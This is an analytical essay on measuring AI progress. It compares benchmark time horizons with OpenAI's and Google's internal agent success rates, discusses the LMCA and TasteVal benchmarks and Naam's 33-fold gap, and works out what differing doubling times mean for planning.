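The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, or LMCA, tests models on work that even experts find hard to check. It contains more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. The nonprofit Redwood Research had experts rate the arguments, and a model's score depends on how closely its ratings match theirs. Todd finds steady improvement over three years and calculates that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues.

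A model could match the experts on LMCA without reasoning as well as they do. It could learn which arguments these raters tend to like, as models on SuperGLUE learned labelers' habits. A model better than the raters would lose points for disagreeing with them, as on ImageNet. LMCA also tests recognizing a good argument, which may be easier than producing one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measures research taste, here the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Each model designs experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent runs them for every model, so programming skill matters less. The score is how much compute the model's experiments need to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about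 every three months since December 2025.

A 2.3-fold lead is a little over one doubling, so at that pace models would have caught up with the best human attempts three to four months before Opus 5.5. The human baseline is demanding because it combines the best results of many people. But each task has a measurable outcome to improve, so results on TasteVal are easier to check than those of much research. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can recognize which problems are worth solving.

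In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

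The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations for one task. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already used LMCA to test this skill in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release (METR, 2026).

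The evaluation designs did improve. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than actual usefulness, since no design was useful. A count of useful designs would be zero in both years and show no progress. The two ratings are too rough to give a rate of progress, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

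### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe something that outside testers can't, which is how often their own researchers' agents finish the work they are given. OpenAI published such figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

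| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as shaky at writing core code.

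These results are consistent with OpenAI's earlier announcement, though they look worse. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) declared that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An intern works under direction, while the November figures count only tasks that agents finished without intervention. An agent can also complete some tasks of several days and still fail most tasks of several hours.

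OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. This could hide a great deal of progress. In the following made-up example, agents improve by 20 points on both kinds of task, but researchers start to trust them with more of the hard ones:

| | Success on routine tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall success |
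|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| October | 70% | 30% | 60% | 46% |

The overall rate rises by only 4 points. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if researchers learned which tasks agents fail and stopped assigning them.

### A 33-fold gap

Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark-based time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. For the same models, the horizons Naam estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures suggest and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

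The internal horizons are only about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These figures are calculated from a separate estimate in Naam's article, which gives the best models of September 1 a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calls that 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's.

The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. METR's November horizons of up to 27 hours are for a 50% success rate, and GPT-5's horizon was about 5.5 times as long at 50% as at 80%. At that ratio, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would be about 5 hours at 80%, which is some 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Much of the 133-fold gap therefore seems to come from the conversion from the capabilities index, while the 33-fold gap is close to the 25-fold estimate based on METR's own measurements.

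OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check on the internal horizons too. The calculation below places each group of tasks at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and fits METR's logistic curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

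The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The table also supports Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly, but the 50% horizon grew almost four times as fast. The success rate used determines whether performance on real work is falling far behind the benchmark trend or keeping fairly close to it.

The 80% figures are much less reliable, because agents succeeded less than half the time in both groups and the curve has to extend far beyond the data. If agents had done worse in October, completing 30% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, because the curve would have been steeper. The 50% horizon would hardly have changed. Success rates on tasks of ten or twenty minutes would make the 80% estimates much more reliable.

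### Explanations for the gap

In an addendum, Naam answers the objections that the Epoch Capabilities Index isn't the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and that some of the tasks in the data may be impossible.

The first objection is strongest against the 133-fold figure, but a comparison with METR's measurements still leaves a gap of about 25-fold at 80% success. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data, although the models may not be the same.

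Outsiders can't settle the second objection. METR had more access than the public for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Newsroom America reports that the study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on that model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, with people still involved in the parts that are becoming automated. Neither finding can be converted into a time horizon, because a company can move faster with agents that do only short tasks.

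Tasks that nobody could complete without asking for help could drastically shorten an agent's 80% horizon. If a tenth of the assigned tasks were like this, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth were, even a perfect agent would never reach 80%, and its horizon would be zero. Counting every request for clarification as a failure makes sense for measuring full automation, but it would make human researchers look unreliable too, because they often get vague instructions and ask what they mean.

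Differences in human speed may matter even more. METR times newcomers to a project, who may take 12 times as long as the engineer who wrote the program. If OpenAI's estimates describe the effort of researchers who know the project, the same work would have a much shorter human time in OpenAI's data than in METR's. A 12-fold difference in speed would account for about 3.6 of the 5 doublings in a 33-fold gap. Ordinary errors in the human times explain much less, since the largest one that ErnestScribbler tested, a factor of 2.3, is only about 1.2 doublings.

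The rest is probably the effect Naam has in mind, the messiness of real work. For example, a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from the week before. Naam credits METR with understanding this and trying to improve its tests.

### How long a gap takes to close

A gap in level can be converted into time. The number of doublings in a 33-fold gap is

log₂ 33 ≈ 5.0,

and at METR's benchmark rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, five doublings take 18 months. On that assumption, agents doing real work in early 2028 would have the horizon that benchmarks suggest for late 2026. A 41-fold gap would take about 19 months.

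The assumption that real work improves at the benchmark rate carries the whole calculation:

| Doubling time for real work | Source of the rate | Time to close a 33-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's benchmark trend | 1.5 years |
| 5 months | OpenAI's data, at 50% success | 2.1 years |
| 19 months | OpenAI's data, at 80% success | 8 years |

These are the times needed to reach today's benchmark horizon, which will have lengthened by then. If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every 5 months, the ratio between them doubles about every 13 months, so the gap widens even though both are improving quickly.

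Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty between METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Naam's comparison runs from 12 minutes to about six and a half hours, so most of it lies above that range, where increases in length are harder to achieve. If ability rose steadily, agents might pass the half-hour mark quickly, and growth in the length of tasks they can do might then seem to slow.

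### Being worse and improving slowly

Todd addresses a more general worry, that AI is improving only at tasks whose results are easy to check. People who hold this view expect AI to become superhuman at mathematics and programming, while weakness in social judgment, strategy and creativity limits its effect on the world. Todd replies that they confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check.

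The distinction between a lower level and slower progress is sound, but it is easy to lose when comparing scores. Suppose AI's ability to write research plans is two years behind its ability to program. If both improve at the same speed, planning will reach programming's current level in two years. If planning improves at half the speed, it will take four years, and programming will have pulled further ahead. The 2026 scores alone would be the same in both cases.

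Todd's evidence that hard-to-check abilities are improving fast varies in quality. LMCA, *TasteVal* and Harvey's benchmark measure performance directly, as does a ranking in which people compare creative writing by different models, where Todd sees steady gains. The other examples mostly show that people use AI more. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and Todd reports that about a fifth of books are now more than 25% AI-generated and bring in about a tenth of revenue. Lower prices and easier access could explain much of that growth even if the quality of AI's work had not improved.

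Todd's list also has a selection problem, because it includes only kinds of work that someone has found a way to score, and such work is often easier to train on. Nobody has measured a trend for the hardest cases, such as choosing a research direction that proves valuable five years later. Epoch AI has a similar reservation about the acceleration it found, which came mainly from mathematics and programming.

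Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Todd's explanation is that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked. The usual training methods still work when feedback is slower or less certain, but they take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over. If so, real work should improve more slowly than benchmarks, as Naam found, and the two would disagree about how much more slowly. A doubling every five months would fit Todd's view, while one every 19 months would fit Naam's.

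*TasteVal* reports a doubling time of three months, which is shorter than METR's, but the two rates can't be compared directly. *TasteVal* measures savings in computing, while METR measures the length of tasks, and a doubling of one has no fixed relation to a doubling of the other.

A company could get better evidence by saving a few hundred of its researchers' real assignments, along with everything an agent would need to attempt them, and giving the same set to each new model. Researchers who didn't know which model had done the work would judge whether it was usable. Changes in the assignments would then no longer affect the results, though old tasks or their solutions might eventually end up in the models' training data.

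### Decisions about today and plans for later

A manager deciding whether to hand a task to an agent needs the level. How high it must be depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's work takes half an hour, and the person starts over if the work is bad. With a 46% success rate, the expected human time is

0.5 + (0.54 × 3) ≈ 2.1 hours,

which saves almost an hour. The agent is worth using, on time alone, whenever it succeeds more than one time in six. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is therefore consistent with heavy use of agents on much longer tasks, as OpenAI's researchers' habits suggest. The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, according to EconoTimes.

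The same success rate would be useless if checking the work took as long as doing it, and dangerous if nobody checked. When an unnoticed mistake takes 300 hours to repair, leaving the agent alone on a three-hour task saves time only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time. A failure rate that halves every few months doesn't make the agent safe to rely on today.

Planning depends much more on the rate of progress than on the current level. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold, compared with 28-fold if it doubles every 5 months and only 2.4-fold if it doubles every 19 months. The fastest and slowest of these differ by about 42-fold, which is larger than the gap Naam describes. A university designing a three-year law degree, or a government writing rules that take effect in 2029, should therefore care more about whether performance on real work is improving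 as fast as benchmark scores than about the exact score on Harvey's test.

Some plans depend on both the rate of progress and the absolute level. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 17 months after its October data. Starting from 2.2 hours, the 50% horizon of agents inside the company would reach about 59 hours by then if it doubled every 3.6 months and about 23 hours if it doubled every 5. Either would be far longer than in 2026, but agents would still fail half the tasks of that length, and someone would have to check which ones had failed.
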